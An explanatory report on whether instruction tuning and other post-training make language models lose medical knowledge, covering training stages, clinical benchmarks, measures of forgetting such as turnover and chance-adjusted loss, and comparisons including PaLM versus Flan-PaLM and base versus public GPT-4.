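# Loss of medical knowledge when language models are instruction-tuned for clinical use

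## How does a language model reach the clinic, and what does each training stage change?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. The models that doctors and patients consult about medicine are trained in several rounds. In the first round, the model learns from an enormous body of writing, and in later rounds it learns to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The later rounds can also cause it to lose facts, so that it gives the wrong answer to a medical question it used to answer correctly.

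In an invented example, a doctor asks whether a patient on simvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, may take the antibiotic clarithromycin. A model replies curtly that the two drugs must not be combined. A developer then tunes that model on medical conversations, and the new version replies politely that the combination is acceptable if the patient takes no more than 20 mg of simvastatin a day and reports any muscle pain. The new answer reads better but is wrong, because Drug Safety Update's *Simvastatin* (2012), a notice from the British medicines regulator, lists clarithromycin among the drugs that patients must not take with simvastatin. These drugs can raise the level of simvastatin in the blood, which increases the risk of muscle damage. The 20 mg limit applies to other drugs, such as amlodipine. The model before tuning is called the parent, and the model that tuning produces is its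 derivative.

Chatbots make errors of this sort. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, a 2026 test of five chatbots on questions about HIV drugs, reports that the chatbot Doubao advised leaving 2 hours between rilpivirine and an antacid, where clinical guidelines require 4. The test compared the chatbots with one another, not with the models they were tuned from, so the error may be unrelated to tuning.

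### Where clinicians use these models

Many American clinicians now ask software about treatment. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, from October 2026, reports on 950,000 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical information. Its monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and the clinicians in the study sent it 270 million queries. Of these queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where a fluent mistake is presumably hardest to catch.

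The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) counts AI of every kind and relies on self-reports. It found that 72% of physicians had brought at least one use of AI into their practice. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the share in 2024. Another 30% used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% to summarise charts, 19% to draft replies to patients' messages and 17% to assist with diagnosis. In November, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* on a newer survey in which use had risen sharply again, both for clinical decisions and for reading the literature, despite physicians' concerns about accuracy.

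These uses depend to different degrees on the knowledge a model has stored in its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A model summarising a chart can draw on the chart itself, but it has to rely on stored knowledge to answer a question about two drugs if it is given no documents.

### Pretraining and medical pretraining

Pretraining comes first. The developer cuts a vast collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each token from the tokens before it. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *PMC-LLaMA*, write out the loss, the quantity that such training drives down:

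L(Φ) = −Σᵢ log Φ(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)

Φ is the model, uᵢ is the token at position i, and Φ(uᵢ | …) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The sum runs over every token in the text. This next-token loss therefore rewards the model for placing high probability on whatever comes next in the text. The model learns medical facts as a by-product, because a model that has stored the contraindications of simvastatin will predict a pharmacology textbook better than one that has not. It learns frequently repeated errors the same way. A model with only this training is called a base model.

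Some developers add a stage of medical pretraining, which keeps the same loss but changes the text. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) surveys these efforts, including one team that mixed biomedical literature with clinical data and another that trained on 3.5 million patient records. Wu and colleagues started from LLaMA, a general base model, and used 4.8 million biomedical papers and 30,000 textbooks, about 79 billion tokens in all. Each training batch combined books, papers and general text in a 15:4:1 ratio. They included the general text mainly to keep the model from losing existing knowledge, so forgetting is a concern even before the model is trained to converse.

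The gains were modest. Training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on papers raised its score on MedQA, a set of American licensing-exam questions, from 44.54% to 44.70%, and adding the textbooks raised it another 1.02 points. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian exam questions, the papers added about 2 points and the textbooks nearly 3 more.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains the model on pairs: an instruction, and a good response to it. Wu and colleagues give the loss for this stage too. Call the instruction I and the response R:

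L(Φ) = −Σ log Φ(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁, I), summed only over the tokens uᵢ that belong to R

The formula is nearly the same as before, but the sum leaves out the instruction, because the instruction stands for what a user will type. The model still receives the instruction as input but isn't trained to predict it. This response-only loss trains the model to reproduce the sample response, token by token, when given the instruction.

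People with autoimmune disease take methotrexate once a week, and the British guidance *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* warns of fatal overdose when they take it daily by mistake. In a 150-token sample response that explains this, the word "week" contributes one term to the loss, or perhaps a few if the response repeats it. The remaining terms cover the greeting, the phrasing, the layout and the advice to see a doctor, so a model can cut its loss considerably by matching style. The loss also has no term for questions that the tuning data leave out. Tuning can therefore erase the answer about simvastatin, because nothing in the loss preserves it while the weights change to fit responses about something else.

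Instruction tuning uses far less text than pretraining. Wu and colleagues used 202 million tokens of instruction data, roughly one four-hundredth the size of their medical corpus. The data included conversations between doctors and patients, examination questions with explanations written by ChatGPT, and questions built from a medical knowledge graph. Using a stronger model to write training data is common. *Refining medical large language models* (Alqahtani et al., 2025) describes MedInstruct-52k, a set of 52,000 medical tasks that its makers produced largely with GPT-4, starting from examples written by experts. Another model has therefore often written the "good response" that a medical model learns to imitate, and the response can contain that model's habits and mistakes.

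Developers draw the line between training stages in different places. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model from Google, uses the term "additional pretraining" and explains it in brackets as supervised fine-tuning, which elsewhere is another name for instruction tuning. Because the label may mislead, readers have to look at the data and the loss to know how a model was trained.

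### Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

After instruction tuning, a developer usually goes on to preference optimisation, which makes the model more likely to produce responses that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate reward model on people's choices and then tunes the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, without a reward model, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Ren and colleagues report that the developers of MedFound, a medical model, used DPO to align it with experts' preferences. A rater may prefer a response because it is correct, or because it is clear and thorough, and the training does not distinguish between these reasons.

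In reinforcement learning on reasoning, the model writes out a chain of reasoning and an answer, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Ren and colleagues name two common algorithms, PPO and GRPO; GRPO compares each attempt with others at the same question. Rewards range from a right-or-wrong signal to evaluations that combine diagnostic accuracy, safety and coherence. Researchers trained AlphaMed using only simple rule-based rewards on multiple-choice questions, and it learned to produce medically sensible reasoning without any sample reasoning to imitate.

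In reinforcement learning on reasoning, the training signal, unlike the response-only loss, can depend directly on whether the answer is right. However, it covers only questions in the training set, and the simplest version scores only the final choice. Instruction tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning on reasoning together make up post-training.

### The deployed system

Clinicians rarely use the model by itself. The vendor adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. The vendor often adds retrieval too, in which software searches a collection of documents and pastes the relevant passages into the prompt. Both can change the model's answers without changing its weights.

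Retrieval can supply a fact that the model gets wrong on its own. *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* compares GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with and without passages from LiverTox, a reference database on drugs that harm the liver. Without the passages, the model gave phenytoin a likelihood score of D (a rare cause of liver injury). With them, it gave the correct score, A (a well-known cause). Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so the error can recur whenever the search misses the right page.

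Instructions in the prompt have less predictable effects. *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning* (Agha and Anwar, 2026) reports that one model scored 42% on 100 hard medical questions under a neutral prompt and 31% when the prompt imposed a nine-step diagnostic protocol. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but it is large enough to justify testing the whole system a hospital plans to use, including the prompt.

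### Why clinicians do not get base models

Even if instruction tuning can make a model lose medical facts, the base model may not suit clinicians, because it continues text and the most likely continuation of a question is not always an answer. Asked about clarithromycin and simvastatin, it may produce a second question, as in an exam paper, or several replies, as in an internet forum. It has not been trained to recognize when to stop or when to say that a patient needs urgent care. Alqahtani et al. warn that models without instruction tuning may give responses that are inaccurate, harmful or at odds with what the user wanted.

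Medical knowledge alone does not enable a model to follow instructions. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) compares Meditron-7B, which has had medical pretraining but no instruction tuning, with four instruction-tuned general models to separate medical knowledge from the ability to follow instructions. Meditron-7B effectively has no chat template, the fixed layout that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A clinic needs a model with both medical knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, so the practical question is how much knowledge the model loses during instruction tuning.

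### Three comparisons that answer different questions

Researchers have looked for that loss by comparing a model before and after some stage of training. The choice of stage matters a great deal, and the literature contains three kinds of comparison that are easy to confuse.

One comparison is between a general base model and its own instruction-tuned version. It shows how turning a text predictor into an assistant changes its medical answers when no medical training is involved. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, using models of 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. It is hard to test both versions fairly. They used a special sampling method for the base models and ordinary repeated sampling for the tuned ones, so a difference in score may reflect the sampling method as well as the models'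 knowledge.

Another comparison is between a parent model and a derivative fine-tuned for medicine. Agha and Anwar made five medical derivatives from Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model. The parent and its derivatives can all converse, so they can be given the same prompt, which makes the scores easier to interpret. But Agha and Anwar call their starting point a parent rather than a base model because its vendor had already post-trained it. Anything the model lost in that earlier training is missing from both sides, so the comparison cannot detect it.

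The remaining kind of study starts from a medically pretrained model and tests whether its specialist knowledge survives tuning for chat. Zou (2026), in *When Domain Pretraining Interferes with Instruction Alignment*, studies a 14-billion-parameter model that went through both steps. PMC-LLaMA is another case, but its scores before and after instruction tuning are not directly comparable. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the medically pretrained model on examination questions before testing it, because it could not yet follow instructions, but tested the finished assistant directly.

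These comparisons get confused because a single model's history can contain more than one of them. Comparing the original LLaMA with the finished PMC-LLaMA measures the combined effect of medical pretraining and the instruction tuning that followed, so a gain from pretraining could hide a loss from instruction tuning.

Comparisons between different companies' models are even weaker. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares a new medical model with several rivals but notes that the results do not isolate the effect of its training recipe, because the rivals were not trained under matched conditions.

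### The benchmarks

Five test sets recur in this research.

- MedQA consists of questions based on the United States medical licensing examinations; its English test set has 1,273, usually with four options each.
- MedMCQA takes four-option questions from past and mock Indian medical entrance examinations, with 4,183 in the test set.
- MedXpertQA poses expert-level questions; its text-only part has 2,450, each with ten options.
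- MedCalc-Bench tests clinical arithmetic, such as risk scores and dosages, in over 1,000 tasks of 55 types.
- HealthBench asks for open-ended responses to health questions, which a judge then scores.

The best recent models score close to the maximum on the easier examinations. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), the best of four recent systems scored 99% on MedQA and 93% on MedMCQA, but 77% on the text part of MedXpertQA. MedQA therefore barely distinguishes the strongest models, though it can still reveal losses in a small or older one.

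A program can mark multiple-choice answers. Open-ended responses are closer to what a clinician reads, but Ren and colleagues caution that their scores can vary with the evaluator. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* finds that rival medical models differ in whether they do well on health conversations or on examination questions. A developer who reports only conversation scores may therefore show an improvement in a derivative that has become worse at examination questions.

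## What counts as knowledge loss, and how is it measured?

When a tuned model gets a question wrong that its parent model got right, it has sometimes lost the fact. But other changes can cause the same error, and they call for different remedies.

### Four changes that look like a lost fact

Suppose an exam question asks which antibiotic a patient on simvastatin must avoid. The parent picks clarithromycin, option C, and the derivative scores nothing. Any of these could have happened:

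- Tuning erased the fact, so the weights no longer favour clarithromycin over the other options.
- The weights still hold the fact, but the prompt does not bring it out. Researchers call this a failure of elicitation, which means getting a model to express what it has stored.
- The derivative wrote "clarithromycin is contraindicated" where the scoring program was looking for the letter C.
- The derivative declined to answer and told the user to ask a pharmacist.

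Formatting is the easiest of these problems to fix, and it matters more for medical models than one might expect. In early trials for *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that models lost marks for correct answers in the wrong format. Smaller models and medically fine-tuned models failed to follow the formatting instructions more often than others. A strict scorer will therefore tend to penalise a medically tuned model more than the model it was tuned from, and the difference will look like forgetting. Warner and colleagues wrote a grading function that accepts the letter, the exact text of the option, or both. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a test of small models on mathematics, labels replies with no readable final answer as extraction failures, separately from wrong answers. It still counts both as incorrect when computing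 accuracy, so readers need the labels to tell them apart.

Studies differ in whether they count refusals as wrong answers. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) sorts replies to short factual questions into correct, incorrect and not attempted, then counts everything except the correct ones as wrong. *ROUNDS* (2026), which tests whether models revise a diagnosis as clinical evidence arrives, counts correct answers that turn wrong separately from those that turn into abstentions. Net accuracy in that test changed by at most 0.80 percentage points, but net accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of loss. The distinction matters in a clinic because a refusal takes up some of the doctor's time, while a confident wrong answer can reach the patient.

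It is much harder to tell an erased fact from one that the prompt fails to elicit. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) devised a recovery test for this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the new training, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining data contained none of the test answers, so the model could answer correctly only if it still stored them. It recovered almost all of the answers when tested early in the training on new people, and 96% when tested at the end, so nearly all of the apparent loss was a failure of elicitation.

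Recoverable and permanent knowledge loss can occur together. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 2 1B, a small openly available model, on new facts and found that its recall of old ones declined. Most of the old facts came back when they subtracted a single component from the change that training had made to each block of weights. The remaining loss came from a slower erosion of individual facts and appears to be permanent.

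Those methods require access to the weights, which hospitals and outside researchers often lack. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use only the model's replies. To check whether a model stores a fact, they show it the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the fact and have it complete the sentence, or answer a question placed at the end of the passage. They sample eight replies and count the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable replies to either task are right. To check whether the model can recall the fact, they ask four questions without the passage, and the model has to pass all four.

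GPT-5 and Gemini 3, then among the strongest models, stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third when they had to answer directly. When models built for reasoning could think first, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. Models also recognised some answers in a list of options but could not produce them unaided. A multiple-choice benchmark may therefore miss failures to recall stored knowledge that a doctor typing an open question would run into.

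None of these three experiments used medical questions, so they do not show how much of the medical loss is recoverable. Whether the right answer is still stored in the weights makes no difference to the patient, but it matters to the developer. A better prompt or some further tuning may recover a stored fact, while an erased one has to be supplied through new training or retrieval.

### Knowledge that a model stores but does not express

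In this research, "hidden knowledge" means knowledge that a model stores but does not express. "Hidden loss" means loss that an average score conceals, and a model can have either without the other.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give hidden knowledge a precise definition. For each question they collect many plausible answers, some correct and some not, and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. A scoring method then assigns each answer a number, and the model's knowledge of the question under that method is the share of pairs ranked the right way round:

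K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all correct–incorrect pairs)

The method can be external or internal. External methods use only the probabilities the model gives to its output, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The study's internal method is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's intermediate computations whether an answer is correct. If the internal method yields a clearly higher K than every external one, the model has hidden knowledge.

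One question in the study asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. For Gemma 2 9B, the example compares two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs. When the answers were ranked by the model's probability of generating them, "BMW" came first at 0.761 and "Volvo" second at 0.012. The correct answer ranked higher in only three pairs, so K, the share of pairs ordered correctly, was 0.375. Asking the model whether each answer was true ordered five pairs correctly. The probe ordered all eight correctly, although "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers.

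Gekhman and colleagues ran the comparison on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe's K exceeded the best external method's by 40% on average, by 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

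The study excluded the facts in the test questions from the probe's training data, which addresses the concern that the probe learned them there. It also compared answers to the same question, so a probe that detected only the model's general uncertainty would be less useful. A stronger objection is that the definition requires the internal method to beat all external methods, and the study tested three. A better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

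The study's main limitation for medical tuning is that Gekhman and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models but not their base models, so it does not show that tuning caused the gap. Testing this would require measuring K in both the parent model and the tuned model. Tuning would have hidden the knowledge if the external score fell while the internal score held steady, and would probably have erased some of it if both fell.

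### Loss that an average score conceals

Hidden loss is simpler to measure, because it takes only a record of which questions each model got right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) described it in models compressed to save memory. Accuracy usually changed by 2% or less, yet 5% or more of the answers could flip between right and wrong. Compression adds no new training data, so a model can lose some correct answers and gain others without being taught anything new.

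Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, turned this idea into a measure of forgetting, which they applied to nearly 30 combinations of model and training. They argue that facts do not average out. A model that has learned the right dose of methotrexate is no safer for a patient on simvastatin if it has forgotten the interaction with clarithromycin. For N questions, they define:

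Forgetting: F = (questions the parent gets right and the derivative gets wrong) ÷ N

Backward transfer: BT = (questions the parent gets wrong and the derivative gets right) ÷ N

The net change in accuracy is BT − F. Turnover, which Agha and Anwar measured for their medical derivatives, is BT + F. The same counts also give retention, the share of the parent's correct answers that the derivative keeps, and acquisition, the share of the parent's wrong answers that the derivative corrects.

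These names are not standard. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) studies models partway between Google's Gemma and its medical version, MedGemma. It uses "medical retention" for the share of MedGemma's improvement over Gemma that such a model keeps. Retention in that sense, even at 90%, does not measure how many of the questions Gemma answered correctly the model still gets right.

In an invented example, a parent model answers 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly and its instruction-tuned derivative answers 790. The derivative misses 70 questions that the parent got right and correctly answers 60 that the parent missed, for a net loss of 10.

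| | Derivative right | Derivative wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent right | 730 | 70 | 800 |
| Parent wrong | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 790 | 210 | 1,000 |

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net change | (790 − 800) ÷ 1,000 | −1 point |
| Forgetting | 70 ÷ 1,000 | 7% |
| Backward transfer | 60 ÷ 1,000 | 6% |
| Turnover | (70 + 60) ÷ 1,000 | 13% |
| Retention | 730 ÷ 800 | 91.25% |
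| Acquisition | 60 ÷ 200 | 30% |

On a 1,000-question test, a drop in accuracy from 80% to 79% could mean that the tuned model lost 10 correct answers and gained none, or that it lost 210 and gained 200. If a developer published only the two accuracies, readers could not tell how many correct answers the model had lost.

### Allowing for lucky guesses

Some of the 70 losses may involve facts that the parent model never had. A guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and if the model guesses right before tuning and wrong afterwards, the question counts as forgotten. Harmon and colleagues use only the accuracies to estimate how often this happens.

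They assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among k options. A guess is wrong (k − 1) times for every time it is right, so the share of questions that a model with accuracy a gets right by luck is:

x = (1 − a) ÷ (k − 1)

For the parent in the example, this is 0.20 ÷ 3, or about 6.7% of all questions. For one of these to count as forgotten, the derivative must also get it wrong. Harmon and colleagues multiply by the derivative's error rate and subtract the result from the raw figure, with zero as the minimum:

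F_chance = (1 − a_parent) ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − a_derivative)

F_true = max(F − F_chance, 0)

In the example, F_chance is 0.067 × 0.21, or 1.4%, so chance-adjusted forgetting is 7% − 1.4% = 5.6%. The correction for backward transfer is also 1.4%, which lowers backward transfer from 6% to 4.6%, so the net change is still −1 point.

They also give an upper limit on the loss, which is the share of questions whose answers the parent knew without guessing: (k × a_parent − 1) ÷ (k − 1). Here it is 73.3%, so the derivative lost about one in thirteen of those answers. Harmon and colleagues note that even the adjusted figure may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge, because correcting for guessing does not show what remains in the weights.

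### What happens when the guessing assumptions fail

The correction depends on two assumptions, that guesses are uniform and that guesses before and after tuning are independent. Both are doubtful.

Models do not guess evenly among the options. Warner and colleagues found that their order affects the answers, particularly in smaller models. Partial knowledge also makes guesses more accurate, since a model that can rule out two of four drugs will guess correctly half the time. If that were true of every guess in the example, k would effectively be 2, F_chance would be 4.2%, and adjusted forgetting would fall from 5.6% to 2.8%.

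The independence assumption can cause a larger error. The formula implies that the parent guesses on about 267 of the 1,000 questions and gets about 67 of them right. It applies the derivative's overall error rate of 21% to those 67, which gives 14 losses due to luck. But the derivative probably lacks the knowledge to answer these questions too. If it guesses again on each one, it will miss three-quarters of them, about 50. Luck would then explain losses on 5% of all questions instead of 1.4%, leaving only about 2% as forgetting.

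The 5.6% estimate can also be too low. Light fine-tuning may leave a model's guesses mostly unchanged, so the derivative repeats the parent's lucky answers. Luck then explains almost none of the 70 losses, and the raw 7% is closer to the truth. The 5.6% is best treated as one estimate within a range of roughly 2% to 7%.

### Whether losses outnumber gains

McNemar's test is the usual way to check whether a difference between two models on the same questions could be due to chance. It ignores the questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and compares the number lost, b, with the number gained, c. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives a common form, with a small correction for the fact that counts are whole numbers:

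χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

With 70 lost and 60 gained, χ² is 81 ÷ 130, or 0.62, and p is about 0.43. If losses and gains were equally likely, an imbalance at least this large would occur about 43% of the time. When the counts are small, researchers can use an exact version of the test, which treats each changed answer as the toss of a fair coin. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses this version for a Yiddish language model.

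McNemar's test checks only whether losses and gains balance, so p = 0.43 is not evidence that the derivative forgot little. A model that lost 70 old facts and gained 70 new ones would show no significant difference. A derivative that lost 20 answers and gained 5 would have forgotten far less than the one in the example, but its χ² would be 7.84 and its p about 0.005.

High turnover also makes a net decline harder to detect. According to *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), the smallest net change that a test will detect 80% of the time is approximately 2.8 × √(turnover ÷ number of questions). With 13% turnover and 1,000 questions, this is 3.2 percentage points, so a real drop of 1 or 2 points would usually go undetected.

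### Comparing the parent with itself

All these measures treat a model's answer to a question as fixed, but models usually generate each token partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from testing one set of questions rather than another equally suitable set. Prediction noise was typically larger than data noise across many benchmarks and pairs of models.

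*Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) shows how much scores can vary between runs of the same model. Three runs of Qwen3-8B, without any tuning, scored 48.0%, 56.6% and 53.5% on GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions. If the second score had come from a parent model and the first from its tuned version, the difference would have looked like a loss of almost 9 points. On MMLU-Pro, a broader exam, the three scores were within a tenth of a point of each other.

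However, a model's answers can change even when its score stays nearly the same. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems of one type on the first run and 8 on the second, but its verdict changed on 7 of the 18. There was no training between the runs. The sample is tiny, but this pattern of small net change and high turnover could be mistaken for an effect of tuning.

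Some apparent forgetting is only random variation between runs. It can be estimated by running the parent model twice, with the same prompt, settings and scorer, and counting the questions it answers correctly the first time and incorrectly the second. If the parent answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance of this is p(1 − p), which is zero for questions it always gets right or always gets wrong, and 25% for those it gets right half the time. The average over all questions is the rate of forgetting to expect when the model hasn't changed.

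In the invented example, suppose the second run of the parent loses 50 answers and gains 50. Tuning would then account for only about 20 of the derivative's 70 losses. If the second run lost only 5 answers, tuning would account for most of the 70. Unlike the chance formula, this control requires no assumption about how models guess, because it includes the parent's actual guessing.

With the randomness turned off, the parent will agree with itself almost perfectly, and the control will show almost no forgetting. But where two options are almost equally probable, even a slight change in the weights can change the answer, which will look like lost knowledge. Similarly, Wang considers lower randomness a brittle solution because it stabilises only the exact same model.

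Sampling several answers per question from the model before and after tuning is more informative than sampling one, but it takes more computation. A fall from eight correct answers out of eight to none is strong evidence that how the model responds to that question has changed. A fall from five to three could easily be noise, yet a test that takes the majority answer would count both as forgetting.

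## Does turning a general model into an assistant reduce its medical accuracy?

The earliest comparisons of general base models with their tuned versions gave opposite results. Google's PaLM answered more medical exam questions correctly after instruction tuning, while OpenAI's GPT-4 answered fewer correctly after the training that prepared it for public release.

### PaLM improved and GPT-4 declined

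*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) compares PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version of it that Google instruction-tuned on a large collection of tasks. The prompts included a few solved examples, which show a base model what kind of answer to give. Flan-PaLM scored higher at every model size on every test. Each table cell gives PaLM's accuracy, then Flan-PaLM's, in per cent.

| Test set | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
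|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 25.7 → 35.4 | 40.9 → 46.1 | 58.9 → 60.3 |
| MedMCQA | 26.7 → 34.5 | 43.4 → 46.2 | 54.5 → 56.5 |
| PubMedQA | 34.0 → 67.6 | 57.8 → 77.2 | 55.0 → 79.0 |

On MedQA, the gain from instruction tuning shrank from 9.7 points in the smallest model to 1.4 in the largest. The smallest PaLM scored about as well as random guessing among four options, so it had almost no medical knowledge to lose, and part of its improvement may have come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. The largest gains were on PubMedQA, where the model reads a research abstract and answers yes, no or maybe. The prompt contains the evidence, so a higher score reflects better reading and answering more than better recall.

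Despite its exam results, Flan-PaLM was not a good adviser. Clinicians judged that 61.9% of its long answers to health questions agreed with the scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers written by other clinicians. The judges did not rate untuned PaLM, so these ratings cannot show whether tuning helped or hurt.

In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) compared the public GPT-4 with its base model on 18 sets of medical questions, some of them overlapping. They ran each set once without examples and once with five. The base model scored higher in 34 of the 36 comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in one. Nori and colleagues put its usual advantage at 3–5%.

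On the four-option version of MedQA, with no examples in the prompt, the base model scored 84.45% and the public model 78.87%. The gap is 71 of the 1,273 questions, so the public model missed at least 71 that the base model answered correctly, though some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. The largest Flan-PaLM model may also have missed some questions that PaLM answered correctly, even though it scored higher overall.

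Nori and colleagues steered both versions of GPT-4 to reply with only a valid answer letter, so refusals and badly formatted answers cannot explain the decline. Some of the decline could reflect knowledge that the test failed to draw out. Neither version could reason before answering, and the gap between them usually narrowed when the prompt included five examples. It fell from 3.9 points to 1.3 on MedMCQA, and from 5.9 to 2.0 on official practice questions for Step 2 of the American medical licensing exam, but only from 5.6 to 4.7 on four-option MedQA.

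OpenAI had found that RLHF did not lower scores on the exams it tried. Nori and colleagues used more medical questions and found that the base model did better than the tuned public model on nearly every set. On one official sample exam, the base model answered 333 of 376 questions correctly without examples, and the public model answered 317. That difference alone might be chance, but the same pattern on much larger sets makes the result hard to dismiss as noise.

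Several differences between the two pairs could explain why PaLM gained accuracy and GPT-4 lost it. GPT-4's base model already did well on exams, so it had less to gain from learning the format and more accuracy to lose. Google tuned Flan-PaLM on a collection of tasks with instructions and solved examples, much like the prompts in the medical tests. OpenAI used RLHF to make GPT-4 follow instructions and to reduce biased, toxic or dangerous output. Nobody varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear from the two results which of them mattered.

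The GPT-4 comparison also measures the effect of all post-training, including preference optimisation. The Flan-PaLM results come closer to testing instruction tuning alone.

### Clinical calculations

In the largest recent comparison on a medical task, Munjal and colleagues tested eight pairs of openly available models on MedCalc-Bench. They measured Pass@20, which counts a question as correct if any of 20 attempts is correct. The first three columns of figures below come from prompts without examples, and the last shows the difference when the prompt included one solved example. A minus sign means the tuned model did worse.

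| Model | Base (%) | Tuned (%) | Difference (points) | Difference with one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 42.69 | 30.37 | −12.32 | +4.97 |
| SmolLM-3B | 61.89 | 39.26 | −22.63 | −1.05 |
| Llama3-3B | 62.08 | 28.94 | −33.14 | −11.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.05 | 56.83 | +4.78 | −4.59 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.11 | 60.17 | −9.94 | −2.86 |
| Llama3-70B | 51.67 | 44.89 | −6.78 | −19.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.99 | 65.81 | +2.82 | −4.20 |
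| Kimi-K2 | 76.22 | 70.11 | −6.11 | −14.61 |

Without examples in the prompt, six of the eight tuned models scored lower than their base models, and Llama3-3B's score fell by more than half. There are good reasons to doubt that these drops reflect forgetting.

The two largest drops may result from a mistake in the table. SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B come from different developers, yet their base models have identical scores in six of the seven categories of calculation and differ by less than a point in the seventh. The base Llama3-3B also scores 10 points higher than the much larger base Llama3-70B. When the prompt includes an example, the two suspect base scores fall by about 16 and 17 points, while every other base model's score rises by about 9 points or more. Copying one model's results into another's row, or mixing up the files, would explain all of this.

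Without these two pairs, the average difference shrinks from −10.4 points to −4.6, with four models losing points and two gaining. The gain for Qwen3-0.6B with one example is also doubtful, because the scores listed for its base model are identical to those for the Qwen3-8B base model in the test without examples.

### Twenty attempts are not equal

Even in the sound rows, the base and tuned models did not have the same chance to succeed. For the base models, Munjal and colleagues used chain-of-thought decoding, which takes the 20 most probable first tokens and has the model continue from each. This often produces 20 different lines of reasoning. For the tuned models, they sampled 20 answers at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls the randomness of the output, and at 0.05 a model will usually write nearly the same answer every time.

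This matters a great deal under Pass@20. If a model has probability p of answering correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

Pass@20 = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰

Pass@20 counts a question as correct if any of 20 attempts is correct. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of being correct, Pass@20 is 64%. If all 20 attempts are identical, Pass@20 is no higher than the score from a single attempt. Munjal and colleagues wanted to find out whether base models could compete with instruction-tuned models when given a stronger sampling strategy, and they leave a test that samples both the same way to future work.

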